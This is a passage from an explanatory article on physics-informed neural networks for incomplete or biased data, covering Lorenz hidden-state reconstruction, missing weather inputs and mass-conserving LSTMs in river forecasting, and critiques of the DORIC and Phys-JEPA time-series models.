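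The physics may help in the second step, because a network that obeys the equation is less free to fit a bad reading. The experiment can't confirm this because all of the networks had the penalty.

### Variables that nobody measured

The clearest use of physics with incomplete data is to recover a variable that is missing from the whole record. The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, has three variables:

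dx/dt = 10 × (y − x)

dy/dt = x × (28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x × y − (8/3) × z

Suppose an instrument records only x. An unconstrained network can learn to forecast x from its past values, but it has no data on y or z. The equations determine both from x, since the first gives y = x + (dx/dt)/10 and the second then gives z = 28 − (dy/dt + y)/x.

*Learning Hidden States in a Chaotic System* (2020) uses this idea to train an echo state network, a recurrent network in which only the output layer is trained. With the Lorenz equations in the loss, the network reconstructed hidden variables that were absent from its training data, whereas earlier methods of this kind needed training data that included them. *Physics-Informed Long Short-Term Memory for Forecasting and Reconstruction of Chaos* (2023) extends the approach to an LSTM that forecasts the measured variables while inferring the hidden ones.

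*Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023) compares a physics-informed LSTM with a purely data-driven one. Both made good short-term forecasts. Over long rollouts, the data-driven LSTM produced clearly wrong statistics and impossible Lyapunov exponents, while the physics-informed LSTM got both right. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two almost identical states drift apart, so a network that gets it wrong misrepresents how quickly forecasts become unreliable. Magri and colleagues calculate this exponent as 0.905 for the Lorenz system, which means a tiny difference grows about 2.5-fold per unit of time.

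This is a strong case for physical constraints because the equations add information that the data lack. The benefit depends on having the right equations. If the model assumed a coefficient of 28 in the second equation but the true value were 27, every inferred z would be 1 too high, and measurements of x alone might not make the error obvious.

Noise makes the reconstruction harder because each step estimates a rate of change, which amplifies measurement error. If the instrument reads x every 0.01 time units with a typical error of 0.01, simple differences give an error of about 0.13 in y and, when x is 8, about 3 in z. A network fitted to a long record can reduce these errors by smoothing over many readings, but the noise is still amplified. Some records don't contain the information needed for the reconstruction, as with the hidden groups in the SIRS epidemic.

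Elhadidy and colleagues also tested spatial gaps in the data. Keeping only 10% of the dye readings roughly doubled the network's error to 60% and doubled the solver's to 5.3%. Adding 10% noise as well barely changed either figure. On the flow over a step, the location of the readings mattered more than their number. When all of them came from a band away from the wall, the network's error was around 100%, while the solver's was 2.4%. The solver could use distant readings because it simulated the whole flow from the inlet to the wall.

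### Weather feeds that fail

Forecasting services more often face a different kind of gap, in which a normally available input fails to arrive. Google's flood-forecasting system, for example, takes weather from four providers, and any of them can have an outage. The study of missing inputs by Gauch and colleagues, which trained river LSTMs on three weather products, compared three remedies. None of them uses physics:

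- Input replacing puts a zero in place of each missing value and adds a flag.
- Masked mean converts each product into a list of numbers of the same length, then averages the lists that are available.
- Attention also averages the lists, but the network chooses the weights.

In the first experiment, each product was missing on a random share of days, from 0 to 60%. NSE fell by about the same amount for all three methods, and the masked mean had a slightly higher Kling–Gupta efficiency. Attention could have learned to favour the best product in each basin, but its weights stayed close to one third each in nearly all basins, so it mostly computed a plain average.

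In the second experiment, one or two products were missing for the whole input period. Networks trained for the remaining products were usually better than the flexible ones, but only by very small margins. A forecasting service can therefore keep one network running through an outage instead of training a separate network for every combination of products.

In the third experiment, one product was available in only 51 of the 531 basins, as happens when a country has its own high-quality weather data. All three methods made better forecasts in those basins than a network trained on all 531 basins with only the two common products. But a network trained on only those 51 basins, with all three products, did at least as well.

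None of these studies compares physics with flags or averaging on the same gaps, so there is no direct evidence on which copes better. The physics-informed LSTMs need known equations that link the missing variable to the measured ones. Flags and averaging need other products that describe the same weather, or at least a training record that shows what usually happens when a product is missing.

A river's water budget is little help in filling in missing rain. Calculating today's rain from it requires today's flow, evaporation and change in storage, and the flow is what the forecaster is trying to predict. A hard constraint could even make forecasts worse when rain data are missing. Suppose a 20 mm storm goes unrecorded and the modeller enters zero rain with a flag marking the gap. An ordinary LSTM can learn to allow for some rain whenever the flag is set. In a mass-conserving LSTM only rain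 adds water, so its forecast can never include those 20 mm.

### Rainfall records that don't agree

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that bias in the records, which averaging can't remove, might help explain why neural networks beat traditional river models. If the recorded rain and flow don't balance, a model that must balance them is at a disadvantage, while an unconstrained network can learn the error and correct for it.

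Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, using 530 US basins and two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. Daymet records more total rain than NLDAS across the eastern half of the country, so at least one of them must be biased. For each dataset, the team trained an ordinary LSTM and a mass-conserving LSTM on all the basins together, and calibrated the Sacramento bucket model separately for each basin. Each forecast was the average of eight versions of the model. The table gives medians over the basins, and the best value for bias in average flow is 0.

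| Measure | Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NSE | NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Bias in average flow | Daymet | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Bias in average flow | NLDAS | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

With Daymet data, the Sacramento model predicted too much flow throughout the eastern basins, from which Frame and colleagues infer that Daymet's rainfall is too high there. Neither neural network overpredicted flow in this way. The mass-conserving LSTM adapted to the bias about as well as the ordinary one, and it predicted total flow over the ten test years slightly more accurately.

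The mass-conserving LSTM could adapt to biased rainfall data because it can send excess water to a trash cell instead of the river. In a hypothetical basin, 1,000 mm of rain falls in a year, 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm reaches the river. A dataset that overstates rainfall by 10% records 1,100 mm. The mass-conserving LSTM can send 700 mm to its trash cell and still predict the correct 400 mm of river flow. The Sacramento model ties evaporation to potential evapotranspiration. If that keeps evaporation at 600 mm, the model sends 500 mm to the river, which is 25% too much.

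The trash cell can also compensate for a dataset that records too little rain, by taking less water, as long as the recorded rain and stored water exceed the river's flow. The two Oregon floods described earlier probably did not meet that condition. Wi and Steinschneider's cap on the trash cell made the network's response to warming more plausible, but it would also leave some of the false rain in the predicted river flow.

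Conserving mass lowered the LSTM's NSE by 0.01 with Daymet and not at all with NLDAS, and the uncertainty in each score is about as large as that loss. By comparison, the ordinary LSTM led the Sacramento model by 0.12 with Daymet and by 0.07 with NLDAS. The ordinary LSTM also had a higher Kling–Gupta efficiency than the mass-conserving one in 323 basins with Daymet but in only 249 with NLDAS, where the mass-conserving one scored higher in 282. The constraint therefore lowered accuracy more with the biased Daymet data, as Beven's idea predicts, but the loss was small.

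Frame and colleagues conclude that forcing the budget to balance explains only a small fraction of the gap between neural and conceptual models, but their mutual information results are less clear-cut. Mutual information measures how much a forecast reveals about the observed flow. Pooled over all basins with Daymet data, it was 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.37 for the mass-conserving LSTM and 0.33 for the Sacramento model. By this measure the constraint accounts for about two fifths of the gap, and NLDAS gives a similar share, although rounding makes both figures rough. These shares are better read as upper limits, because other design differences between the two LSTMs may also have contributed to the drop. Most of the Sacramento model's disadvantage must come from its other equations.

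Both neural networks were more accurate with Daymet than with NLDAS, even though Daymet is biased. A steady bias doesn't destroy information. A gauge that always reads 10% high tracks storms as well as a correct one, and a network can learn the right conversion to river flow. That correction works only while the bias stays the same, and Frame and colleagues trained and tested on the same product. If a forecasting service replaced Daymet with an accurate product, a network that had learned to discount the rain would predict too little flow. A hard water budget wouldn't prevent this if the network could still discard water through a trash cell.

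Bias can also come from an error in the physical law. When Elhadidy and colleagues set the dye's diffusion rate to twice its true value in their methods, the physics-informed network's error on the flow over a step rose from 2.7% to 145%. The solver's error rose from 13% to 22%, starting higher because its run was shortened. A wrong constant in a network's loss causes the same problem as a biased instrument, because the data and the law disagree and more data won't resolve the disagreement.

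### Laws for traffic and exchange rates

Some papers apply physics penalties to general collections of time series and report that the penalties help with noise. *Signals, Concepts, and Laws* (Ma, Gao and Tran, 2025) presents DORIC, a transformer tested on electricity use, road traffic, weather, influenza-like illness, exchange rates and the temperature of electrical transformers. No conservation law governs exchange rates, so it matters what the penalty enforces.

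DORIC first compresses the recent past into five numbers: the average level, the latest change, a "power", the size of the main cycle and the volatility. The loss then penalises departures from five relations, which the paper describes as first-principles constraints. Three of them are:

1. change in the average level = latest change
2. latest change − previous change = power / last value
3. power = last value × latest change

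The third relation is a definition. Substituting it into the second gives

latest change − previous change = latest change

which is true only if the previous change was zero. A series that met both relations exactly at every step would never move. The first relation fails on ordinary data too. If a series that has been flat jumps by 10, its average over 25 steps rises by 0.4, while the relation requires a rise of 10. A further relation pulls the forecast back towards the recent level, with coefficients learned from the data.

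As a soft constraint, this amounts to a preference for smooth forecasts, which may be useful on noisy data but isn't physics. This preference would also explain why DORIC's humidity forecasts vary less than the real humidity, a weakness that Ma and colleagues observed.

The evidence for the penalty's value is inconsistent. In the main text, average squared error rises from 0.328 to 0.547 without the penalty, which is reported as a 63% increase but is actually 67%. The per-dataset errors in the appendix average 0.248 with the penalty and 0.332 without it, an increase of 34%. When Ma and colleagues added random noise of 30% of each series' spread to the inputs, DORIC's error rose by 12%, compared with 47% and 51% for two older transformers. They didn't test DORIC without its penalty this way, so its tolerance to noise could come from the five summary numbers, three of which use a whole window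 of readings. A simple linear model also beat DORIC on two of the six datasets, and on the transformer data its squared error was less than a third of DORIC's.

*Phys-JEPA* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead applies physical constraints to the network's internal state. The network predicts a compact internal summary of the future and then decodes it into a forecast. Part of the summary has to reproduce measured quantities such as pressure, temperature and humidity, and the predicted change in those quantities has to match the observed change. These constraints include no equation that relates one variable to another. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the measured quantities for electricity and traffic are only rough indicators.

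The gains were small. For forecasts 24 steps ahead, the squared error fell by 1.7% on weather data from the German city of Jena and by 2.7% on traffic. The method beat the ordinary network on traffic at all four forecast lengths, by up to 6%. Its electricity forecasts were 1% worse at 24 steps, 7% worse at 48, 6% better at 96 and 2% better at 192. Nie and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance. They also tried a conventional physics penalty on the output, which raised the electricity error by 1.5% and left the traffic error almost unchanged.
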